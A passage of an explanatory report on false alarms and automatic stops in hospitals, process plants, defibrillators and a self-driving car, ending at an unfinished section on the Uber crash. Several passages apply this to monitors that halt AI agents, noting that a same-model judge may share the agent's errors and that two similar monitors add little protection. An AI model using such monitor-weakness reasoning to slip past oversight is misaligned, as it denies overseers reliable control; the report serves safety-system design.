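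Most of the alarms appeared only as text on a screen, because the hospital had reserved sound for those it considered clinically important. The other 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day, with about 66 beds occupied on an average day. A nurse with two patients would hear an average of 2.6 of their alarms every ten minutes, somewhat above the refinery operator's target of one or two, as well as the alarms of patients in nearby beds.

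Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 audible alarms of six heart-rhythm types. They could see seven electrical traces of the heart, called leads, and any blood-pressure and oxygen signals. If the monitor reported that the heart had stopped but one lead showed a heartbeat, they judged the alarm false. When pairs of researchers independently judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95% of them.

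| Alarm | What sets it off | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic electrical waves with no proper beats | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more beats in a row from the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | The same, at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 95% |
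| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more beats in a row from the lower chambers, at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 97% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 88.8% |

Some press accounts applied the 88.8% false-alarm rate to all 1.15 million heart-rhythm alarms, but the researchers judged only about 1% of those. Nearly three quarters of the 1.15 million were for extra heartbeats, which nobody checked. One patient produced 5,725 of the alarms in the table, or 45%. Even assuming all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms in the table were false.

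False alarms occurred more often because the monitor's software failed to use a good signal than because the signal was bad. Only 9% of the false alarms came with a poor-quality signal. In 91% of false asystole alarms, at least one lead clearly showed a heartbeat. The patient with 5,725 alarms had weak signals in the limb leads but an adequate one in the chest lead. A patient brushing their teeth could produce what looked like ventricular tachycardia in six leads while the seventh showed a normal rhythm. The bedside screen displayed only two of the seven leads. Software that used all seven could probably have avoided many of these false alarms.

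### True alarms that needed no treatment

Ventricular tachycardia can stop the circulation if it continues, but short runs often end harmlessly. Guidelines call for treating an episode only if it causes symptoms or lasts at least 30 seconds. UCSF's monitors correctly detected 502 episodes. One patient had 334 of them, and an implanted device ended each one. Of the other 168, 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, so 93% were too short to treat.

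Those short episodes show that a true alarm can be non-actionable, meaning it calls for no response. False alarms and true but non-actionable ones need different remedies. Better use of the leads could have removed thousands of false tachycardia alarms, but not the 156 true ones for short episodes. A delay timer could have silenced most of those.

Drew and colleagues considered a 30-second delay, which would match the guideline, too extreme. All 12 of the long episodes were life-threatening, and only one of the six patients who had them survived to leave hospital. (Three had asked not to be resuscitated.) A 30-second timer would have delayed the alarm in all 12 episodes, and, as with the petrol tank, the alarm has to leave time for a response. A ten-second timer would have removed 143 of the 168 true alarms and still sounded for all 12 long episodes.

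Some alarms become non-actionable when medical knowledge changes. In the late 1960s, doctors thought that extra heartbeats from the lower chambers led to fatal rhythms. Nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs, so manufacturers built alarms to detect them. In 1989 a clinical trial found that the drugs caused more deaths than a placebo. Nearly 25 years later, UCSF's monitors still generated 854,901 alarms for extra beats in a month, although the hospital had set them to be silent. A plant's rationalization team would have approved such an alarm in 1970 but would reject it today.

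Adjusting the monitor's settings for an individual patient could have prevented other alarms. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, and the hospital's default upper limit was 130. The irregular rhythm and the high rate together set off about 211 alarms an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the heart-rate limit to 150 and set the rhythm alarm to silent.

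Other hospitals have had results similar to UCSF's. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine et al., 2016) covered 24 observational studies, in which the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 36%. Adult wards had the highest shares, 20% to 36%, and one children's ward had only 1%. Part of this range comes from inconsistent methods, since many studies relied on one person's judgement of which alarms were actionable. A more recent review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, gives estimates that 72% to 99% of alarms were non-actionable in earlier studies, and up to 94% in newer research summaries.

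### Do more alarms make nurses slower?

A high share of useless alarms doesn't by itself show that nurses respond less well to the useful ones. Paine and colleagues found nine studies of response, but only two compared nurses' response times with the number of alarms around them. In the first, nurses on an adult ward took an average of 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, and 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no detectable difference.

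Bonafide and colleagues ran the second study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, using video. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The team placed small cameras in patients' rooms and at the nurses' station, then matched the footage to the monitors' alarm log. They measured response time from the start of an audible alarm until a staff member entered the room or looked at the central screen.

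The first video study, published in 2015, covered 210 hours and 5,070 alarms. About 13% of alarms in the children's intensive-care unit and 1% on the ward were actionable. In both places, nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when more non-actionable alarms had sounded in the previous two hours. This is the most direct evidence that alarm fatigue exists outside the laboratory.

A larger study in 2017 covered 551 hours on one children's ward, with 100 patients, 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses took seven minutes on average to respond, but under one minute when the alarm was actionable. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal rhythms. They were also faster when they had only one patient or when no family member was in the room, and they slowed a little with each hour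 of the shift. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster.

The hospital suggests that its nurses were good at predicting which alarms mattered. The system also sent them many alarms as text messages, which gave them some basis for these predictions. A nurse who read a message, correctly judged that the child was fine and stayed where they were would still count as slow, so a seven-minute average could partly reflect good judgement, as ignoring imprecise alarms did in the laboratory.

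But the one-minute figure is less reassuring than it looks. It rests on few alarms, because hardly any on such a ward are actionable. The definition also favours a fast result, because an alarm counted as actionable if a clinician came and was seen to treat the patient or consult a colleague about it. The researchers also counted serious episodes that nobody witnessed, which reduces the bias, but an episode that a nurse reached late might look less serious on video than it was.

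None of these studies assigned nurses at random to hear many alarms or few. Sicker patients set off more alarms and also need more care, so a nurse may respond late because they are busy with another patient. The adult-ward result, in which the total number of alarms mattered but the number of false alarms didn't, is at least as consistent with a heavy workload as with lost trust in the alarms.

The effect may also be small in some places. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The high-severity time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, and the low-severity time rose by one second for about every five. Confirming an alarm may be quicker than attending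 to the patient, so these times are not comparable with Philadelphia's. Alarm exposure probably does slow staff down, but no study gives a number that a designer could put into the cost rule.

### What happened when hospitals reduced alarms

Paine and colleagues found eight studies of practical remedies, and only five checked whether the change had harmed anyone. The table gives the main results.

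| Change | Type of study | Effect on alarms | Check for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen alarm at 85% instead of 90%, in a recovery room | Randomized trial | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6% of patients, against 2% |
| Disposable electrode wires | Randomized by group | 29% fewer lost-signal alarms | No adverse outcomes |
| New electrodes every day | Before and after | 46% fewer per bed per day | None |
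| Wider limits, delays, daily electrodes and earlier removal of monitors, on a children's ward | Before and after | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed sudden deterioration |
| Changed alarm levels and limits on a Boston cardiac unit | Before and after | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |

The randomized trial of oxygen limits deserves the most weight, and its result is a reason for caution about lowering alarm limits. With the alarm set at 85%, three times as many patients had a real spell of low oxygen lasting more than a minute as with the higher limit. Presumably the earlier alarm had prompted staff to wake the patient or give oxygen before the level fell further. An observer could have classed many of these earlier alarms as needless because the response to them had worked.

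A delay may be a better way to remove brief alarms. When the researchers reanalysed the trial's data, adding a 15-second delay at the 90% limit reduced alarms by about as much as lowering the limit, but it also delayed detection of sudden, severe drops. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016) tested combinations of limit and delay on the stored records of 962 patients. Changing from a 90% limit with a 15-second delay to an 88% limit with a 25-second delay removed 62% of alarms. The share of alarms for dips that ended within a minute fell from 71% to 27%.

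Replaying old records cannot show that the new settings are safe. Some of the recorded dips may have ended quickly because a nurse responded to an alarm. With looser settings, the same patients might have got worse.

Smoothing the reading can also reduce alarms, but it hides information. *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* analyzed data from ten newborns and found that averaging oxygen over 16 seconds instead of 2 would have cut alarms by 53%. The remaining alarms would have lasted about twice as long, and the smoothed signal masked the number and severity of the episodes. Keeping the 2-second average and adding a 15-second delay would have cut alarms by 67%.

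Changing electrodes daily is cheap and probably harmless. However, the study that reported a 46% reduction in alarms included no statistical test, and UCSF's results suggest that fresh electrodes would prevent few false rhythm alarms, since most of these occurred when the signal was good.

### Limits for each patient

In the records that Lansdowne and colleagues studied, a tenth of patients accounted for 57% of the oxygen alarm rate at the tightest of the four main settings and 82% at the loosest. This is a strong reason to adjust limits for each patient. But the patients with the most alarms rarely had them all the time. Even at the tightest of these settings, 61% of three-hour periods had no alarms, so a limit that suits a patient in the morning may be wrong by evening.

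Nurses have little time to keep adjusting alarm limits, and at UCSF they often left the defaults in place. Drew and colleagues proposed that the monitor should suggest a new limit when a patient's readings hover near the old one, and suggest restoring the default once the patient improves. The second prompt is as important as the first because, without it, a limit that somebody loosened during a bad night may remain loose until the patient leaves.

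*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) reports on software of this general kind in a 56-bed intensive-care unit. After the unit introduced it, fewer nurses reported seeing an important alarm ignored, but oxygen alarms did not decrease. Changing the defaults for everyone also has limits. In a pilot in a transplant and cardiac unit, disabling many rhythm alarms, adding a ten-second oxygen delay and giving nurses standard training were not enough to improve alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*).

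### Boston's attempt to make every alarm count

During a six-week pilot on a 24-bed cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center, audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967, according to Medical Xpress' *Boston Medical Center alleviates alarm fatigue by decreasing noise* (2014). If every bed was full, that was a drop from about 520 alarms per bed per day to about 60.

The hospital had used a middle level of "warning" alarms, which staff did not have to answer at once. Linson (2014), in *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue*, explains that the hospital raised these warnings to the "crisis" level, which requires an immediate response, and had nurses adjust the alarm limits for each patient. It also removed many lower-level alarms. These changes brought the unit's alarms close to the process industry's definition of an alarm.

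The two hospitals made opposite changes to the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm. Boston moved it to the crisis level so that nurses would see it, while UCSF made it silent. UCSF has the better case because 95% of these alarms in its data were false, none was associated with a cardiac arrest, and guidelines recommend no treatment for the true ones. However, the change removed only roughly 4,400 alarms, about 1% of the month's audible total.

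Staff in Boston sensibly reviewed incident reports daily during the pilot to look for harm, but a small pilot can detect only frequent harm. Twenty-four beds over six weeks provide at most 1,008 patient-days. If a unit sees no missed emergency in that time, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 patient-days, at the usual 95% confidence level. Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing that an alarm should have sounded.

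The hospital later extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, and weekly alarms fell from 1 million to 400,000, according to Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue*. In an award entry published by ECRI, a patient-safety organization, the hospital said there had been no incident reports or cardiac-arrest calls in its medical and surgical units with heart monitoring since the pilot. This is encouraging, but the hospital reported it itself and did not randomly assign similar units to keep the old settings.

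### Software that suppresses false alarms

Another option is to leave the monitor's limits alone and have a second program check each alarm before it sounds. PhysioNet, a free archive of medical recordings, made this the subject of its 2015 competition. Entrants received 750 recordings of life-threatening rhythm alarms, labelled true or false by experts, and wrote programs to decide which alarms to suppress. The organizers tested the programs on 500 more that they had kept hidden. The score was

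100 × correct decisions / (correct decisions + false alarms kept + 5 × true alarms suppressed)

Suppose a program receives 100 alarms, of which 40 are true. It scores 40 if it suppresses nothing and 23 if it suppresses everything. If it suppresses 53 of the 60 false alarms but also 3 of the 40 true ones, it scores 80. The best program that had to decide at the moment of the alarm scored about 81. The best program that could examine another 30 seconds of recording scored about 85, but the UCSF researchers considered a 30-second wait too long for ventricular tachycardia.

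The weight of five is low for alarms that may signal a cardiac arrest. In the example, the three lost true alarms count as 15 false ones, far fewer than the 53 false alarms removed. If a missed arrest is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the three count as 150, and patients would be better off with no suppression. A program with a winning score could therefore still be unsafe to install. The competition did show that software could remove most false alarms using information the monitor already collects, which supports UCSF's finding about the unused leads.

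### Hospital rules and the missing outcome trials

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued an alert about alarms in 2013. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number was probably higher. The commission then made alarm safety one of its national goals. Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, note that hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority by July 2014 and have policies for managing alarms by 2016.

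The requirement is still in force, although the commission replaced its National Patient Safety Goals with National Performance Goals in January 2026. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) says the change introduced no new requirements. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) require each hospital to identify its most important alarms, partly by considering whether each one is needed or only adds to alarm fatigue. The hospital must also write down who may change a limit or switch an alarm off, and when. These rules resemble a plant's alarm philosophy and management of change, but they set no numerical targets, so a hospital could comply and still have 187 audible alarms per bed per day.

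Recent studies have mostly continued to measure effects on alarms and staff. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, gave nurses in two Israeli intensive-care units the authority to set alarm limits, which most of the country's hospitals had reserved for doctors. They compared observations and staff surveys from before and after the change. A controlled study, *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, found that nurses who used a reminder tool adjusted limits more often than a comparison group and responded faster than they had before. A review, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, calls some comprehensive programmes effective at reducing alarm fatigue, which is a separate outcome from patient survival.

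No randomized trial has yet shown that a method of reducing monitor alarms improves patients' outcomes. The closest evidence comes from a Dartmouth hospital that introduced continuous oxygen monitoring on a ward, with an alarm limit of 80% and a 15-second delay. Paine and colleagues report that emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days, with only four alarms per patient per day. The study also included comparison wards. But the hospital was adding monitoring, so the benefit may have come from detecting problems that nobody had been looking for, and the low limit may only have made the new alarms tolerable.

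A trial with death as its outcome would need many hospitals, because deaths from a missed alarm are rare and patients in intensive care die of many other causes. Researchers have run such a trial for implanted defibrillators, which treat the patient automatically after a delay.

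## Plant shutdown systems and implanted defibrillators, which act without asking

A nurse can check the patient and ignore a bedside monitor's false alarm, but an implanted defibrillator that misreads a heart rhythm may give the patient an electric shock. A plant's shutdown system also acts without waiting for a person, as does any monitor that cuts a robot arm's motors or blocks a coding agent's command. Because nobody screens out the false stops, each one takes full effect. People can't learn to ignore them, and if they come too often, the only relief is to disable the device.

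A false trip, which engineers call a spurious trip, can do harm beyond lost production. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, lists stress on equipment, hazards during restart and loss of confidence in the system. Some false trips are directly dangerous, as when an airbag inflates while somebody is driving. If one stop in 50 causes an accident as bad as the hazard it was meant to prevent, the cost rule raises the threshold in the earlier example from 2% to about 4%.

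Plants therefore aim for far fewer false trips than false alarms. A refinery operator may get an alarm or two every ten minutes. In contrast, Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* describes a very large chemical plant where two shutdowns a year justified an engineering project. Its engineers installed three transmitters, used the middle reading and improved the valves, and shutdowns fell to fewer than one every five years.

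IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classifies a spurious trip as a "safe failure". IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, still requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for every automatic safety function. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) finds that safety engineers often overlook this requirement, partly because neither standard explains how to calculate the rate.

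### Control, alarm, interlock, shutdown

The petrol tank from the alarm review illustrates the usual order of layers. A controller adjusts the inlet valve to keep the level at, for example, 10 metres. If the level rises too far above that, an alarm alerts the operator. The next layer is the automatic shutoff, an interlock that closes a valve on this tank alone. If the level still rises, a wider shutdown stops the depot's pumps. Later layers disrupt more work when they act unnecessarily, so they should act less often.

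Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* describes a similar tank whose overfill protection has its own level sensor, logic unit and valve. Suppose the controller overfills the tank once in ten years, this separate trip fails to act one time in a hundred, and nobody answers the alarm. The tank then overflows once in 1,000 years. If the trip instead reads the controller's own gauge, and a faulty gauge causes half of the controller's failures, the trip gets the same wrong reading in those cases and the tank overflows about once in 20 years.

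An agent that judges whether its own next command is safe has the same weakness as a tank with only one gauge. Adding a separate device is not enough by itself, because that device can fail too, as the independent high-level switch did at Buncefield.

### Sensor voting

A trip's sensor can fail by giving a false high reading, which shuts down the plant unnecessarily, or by sticking at a normal reading, which nobody notices until the next test or emergency. In an example from the refining trade magazine PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), each sensor gives a false high reading once in 100 years on average (s = 0.01 a year) and sticks once in 50 years (d = 0.02 a year). Technicians test the sensors once a year (T = 1).

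The probability that a sensor is stuck rises from zero just after a test to about dT just before the next one. It averages dT/2, so a trip with one sensor would fail in 1% of emergencies.

With two sensors, the designer must decide what happens when they disagree. If either one can trip the plant (one out of two), the trip fails only when both are stuck. The probability of that is (dt)² at time t after a test, and it averages (dT)²/3 over the year. But either sensor can also cause a false trip, so false trips double.

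If both sensors must agree (two out of two), a false trip requires a false reading from the second sensor before anyone has repaired the first. First false readings occur at a rate of 2s a year, and the other sensor follows within the repair time R with probability sR, so false trips occur at a rate of 2s²R a year. But a single stuck sensor now disables the trip, and the probability of that is dT.

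When shutdown requires two of three sensors to agree, one faulty sensor can neither trip the plant nor prevent a trip. Three sensors form three possible pairs, so both formulas for a pair failing together are multiplied by three.

| Sensors needed for a trip | False trips per year | In 10,000 years | Probability of failing to act | In 10,000 emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | s | 100 | dT/2 | 100 |
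| One of two | 2s | 200 | (dT)²/3 | 1.3 |
| Two of two | 2s²R | 1 | dT | 200 |
| Two of three | 6s²R | 3 | (dT)² | 4 |

PTQ's figures imply a repair time of half a year. Ye expects it to be under 100 hours, because somebody usually notices a false reading quickly. False trips would then be even rarer when two sensors must agree. With either repair time, two-out-of-three voting greatly reduces both kinds of error, because the extra sensors provide new information.

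### When the sensors fail together

These numbers hold only if the sensors fail independently. But a technician may miscalibrate all three with the same faulty instrument, or cold weather may freeze them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and often represent it with β, the fraction of a sensor's failures that it shares with the others.

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed β values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. The industry's data handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For transmitters, which measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, the value rose from 6% to 15%. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, so a plant would do better to measure its own β. The table shows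 how a β of 15% changes the example.

| Sensors needed for a trip | False trips in 10,000 years: independent | With 15% shared | Failures in 10,000 emergencies: independent | With 15% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One of two | 200 | 185 | 1.3 | 16 |
| Two of two | 1 | 16 | 200 | 185 |
| Two of three | 3 | 17 | 4 | 18 |

Two-out-of-three voting is still more than five times better than a single sensor on both counts, but it would have reduced failures to act by a factor of 25 if the sensors failed independently. Fifteen of its 18 failures come from the shared cause, so adding a fourth identical sensor would do little. Lundteigen and Rausand get a similar result using other failure rates. With a β of 10%, shared causes account for about 87% of the failures in their calculation.

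The false-trip figures are rougher because Hauge and colleagues measured failures to act, and β may differ for false trips. For example, a stuck actuator can prevent several valves from closing, but it won't make them close early. Shared causes also slightly improve two of the table's entries. exida, a safety consultancy, explains that when one stuck sensor is enough to disable the trip, two sensors sticking at once do less harm than two sticking on separate occasions.

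The same arithmetic applies to two monitors that watch one agent. The earlier monitor misses 10% of hazards and halts 1% of harmless actions. If a second, equally good monitor can also halt the agent, and the two make errors independently, together they miss 1% of hazards and halt about 2% of harmless actions. A single monitor would have to halt 10% of harmless actions to miss 1% of hazards.

But suppose both monitors run on similar language models and share half of their misses. Together they would then miss about 5% of hazards. The designer could get the same result from one monitor by lowering its threshold until it halted about 2.4% of harmless actions, so the second monitor adds almost nothing. The one-half figure is invented, but a developer can measure the real one by giving both monitors the same known hazards and counting how often both miss. A more promising pair, such as a language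 model and a fixed list of forbidden commands, would fail for different reasons.

### Machine guards that workers defeat

Ye warns that operators who no longer trust a trip may bypass it, temporarily or for good. The best figures on bypassing come from German factories, where many machines have guards that stop the machine when somebody opens a door or reaches inside. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) investigated the practice for the country's accident insurers. According to a statement on the report from DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, about 1,000 safety experts estimated that protective devices were bypassed on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, either permanently or some of the time. One reason was to make the work simpler or faster.

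The insurers' research institute surveyed about 840 safety specialists in another study that ended in 2022. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), the specialists estimated that workers had tampered with the guards on more than a quarter of machines, causing around 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. Supervisors tolerated tampering more often than the institute had expected. According to DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, tolerance by management was associated with more tampering and more accidents. Most people who work at such a machine know about the tampering, but few feel at greater risk, according to a DGUV leaflet (2021).

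These figures are experts' estimates, not inspection results. The fall from 37% to about a quarter may not be a real improvement, since a later DGUV summary describes the 2006 figure as covering only safeguards on metalworking machines. The surveys also don't separate false stops from correct stops that workers find a nuisance, such as when a guard stops a machine every time someone clears a jam. They do show that people disable protection that gets in their way, often enough to matter to anyone choosing a threshold.

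If a strict guard catches 99% of hazards but workers disable it on a quarter of the machines, it catches about 74% overall. A laxer guard that catches 90% protects more people if everyone leaves it on. A coding agent's developer faces a similar choice when users can switch off permission checks.

### A trial of slower defibrillators

Patients cannot bypass the defibrillators in their chests, so a trial of the devices' settings can measure the direct harm from false actions. The device counts heartbeats, and when the rate stays above a limit for a set time, it delivers either a shock or a burst of fast pacing pulses to interrupt the rhythm. Doctors used to choose low limits and short delays. They accepted more needless shocks because they believed only rapid treatment could prevent sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*.

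Moss, Schuger and colleagues tested that belief in the MADIT-RIT trial, reported in *Reduction in inappropriate therapy and mortality through ICD programming* (2012). They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three defibrillator settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The patients were at high risk of dangerous heart rhythms but had no history of them. The researchers counted treatment as inappropriate if the rhythm that triggered it did not come from the lower chambers of the heart, as when a disturbance in the upper chambers made the heart beat fast.

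| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| Delay at 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Delay at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Patients whose first treatment was inappropriate | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients whose first treatment was appropriate | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Deaths | 34 of 514 (6.6%) | 16 of 500 (3.2%) | 18 of 486 (3.7%) |

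Both new settings cut inappropriate treatment by about three quarters or more. The risk of death was also 55% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one (plausible range 15% to 76%). It was 44% lower with the delayed setting, a reduction just short of statistical significance. These randomized results are evidence that a system that acts less often can be safer as well as less of a nuisance.

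Appropriate treatments also fell, but the patients did not faint significantly more often, so many of the fast rhythms must have ended by themselves, as most of the short episodes on UCSF's monitors did. A device that stops a dangerous rhythm has therefore not necessarily saved a life. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* makes this point about defibrillators worn outside the body. Similarly, developers can't assume that every justified halt of an agent averted a disaster.

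The trial did not establish why the death rate was lower. Shocks can injure the heart, so fewer shocks may explain it, but the new settings also reduced pacing. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) raises the possibility that the pacing itself did harm and describes the findings as hypothesis-generating. Only 68 patients died, so a few more or fewer deaths in one group would have changed the result noticeably. The trial also provides little evidence about patients who have already survived a dangerous rhythm.

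The lesson from implanted defibrillators applies only to agents whose hazards resemble arrhythmias. Waiting 60 seconds before treatment helped because many arrhythmias end on their own within that time, but a command that deletes a database does not undo itself. The delayed setting also waited only 2.5 seconds for the fastest rhythms, which leave the least time to act.

### Later advice on programming

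Other studies support slower settings. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* also describes an earlier study, PREPARE, in which 9% of patients with less aggressive settings received a shock in the first year, against 17% of the comparison group. In ADVANCE III, a randomized trial, doctors set some devices to wait until 30 of the last 40 heartbeats were too fast, instead of 18 of the last 24. This is the same kind of timer as the three-out-of-four rule for plant alarms. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the longer count reduced inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting.

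Devices in a registry of more than 500 patients had an even higher threshold, treating only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. About 2% of the patients received inappropriate treatment each year. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports that 1.9% had symptoms from slower rhythms that the device did not treat, and that the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. The registry had no comparison group, so its evidence is weaker than that from the trials.

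*Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, a study of Japanese patients, describes the programming recommended after MADIT-RIT. The device should treat rhythms promptly only above a limit of 200 to 250 beats a minute. From 170 beats a minute up to that limit, it should either wait 60 seconds before treating the rhythm or only record it.

With modern settings, about 7% of defibrillator patients still get an inappropriate shock within four years, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. The paper proposes a phone app through which patients could confirm whether they need treatment. The device would then ask before treating, but it would still have to act alone when the patient had fainted.

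### Language-model agents in a simulated plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, November 2026) tested language-model agents as operators of a simulated acetone plant that kept its automatic trips. The plant had eight controllers, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks, six of which stop the whole plant. The agents could change targets, reduce the feed, start standby pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment, but they could not alter a trip threshold or override an interlock.

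An automatic halt can happen in stages, as it does in the reactor's pressure protection. Pressure is normally 3.0 bar. At 4.00 bar an interlock turns off the heating and opens the vents, but lets the feed continue because it helps absorb heat. At 4.35 bar another interlock restricts the feed and stops the plant.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. With no agent, 18 ended in a plant stop. They then tested four small language models with five ways of checking each proposed action before it took effect. The first checked only whether the plant could carry out the command. The second called the same model again as a judge. The third simulated the next 30 minutes on an exact copy of the plant. The fourth used rules that required evidence, authority and the correct procedure for each action, and the fifth combined rules with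 a simulation. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, that ended in a plant stop.

| Agent | No check | Same-model judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

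Every agent prevented some stops, but the judge rarely helped and twice made things worse. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that a judge built on the same model may share the agent's errors, which would be a common-cause failure. But they ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance.

The rules helped the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, most, perhaps more by prompting good actions than by blocking bad ones. When a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without a check. With the rules, which made it fill in a structured record for each action, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes.

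The interlocks limited the damage when an agent made matters worse. In one scenario a drum was leaking, and GPT-5 nano, with no check on its actions, lowered the drum's target level, so the controller drew off even more liquid. The low-level interlock stopped the plant at about 23 minutes instead of 46. The study scored this as a $20,000 loss, but without the interlock the drum would have kept draining. Every scenario ran with interlocks, so the number of accidents they prevented is unknown. The interlocks also read the plant's true state and had no sensor faults, an advantage that real trips lack.

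Fewer stops were not always better. In four scenarios the condenser lost cooling, and the researchers found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within safe limits. Stopping was probably the right result in those cases, and an agent that kept the plant running would have deserved suspicion.

Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the simulated plant while the agents computed their decisions, which made the results better than they would be in real time. When the pump that returns liquid to the distillation column failed and nobody intervened, the plant tripped about seven minutes later. Mistral with the simulation check took nearly seven minutes on average to make one decision, so a running plant would probably have tripped first.

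## Uber's test car in Tempe and the delay added to prevent false stops

The simulated plant could pause while an agent checked its next action, but a car keeps moving while its software checks whether a hazard is real. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep the car from braking violently for hazards that did not exist.

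The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras, a laser scanner and its own driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if needed.

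### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software took the woman to be | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
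| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right. Three tenths of a second later, that was no longer possible, and the one-second delay began. The car slowed slightly during the delay, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. When the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h (39 mph), and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

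### Why the car waited

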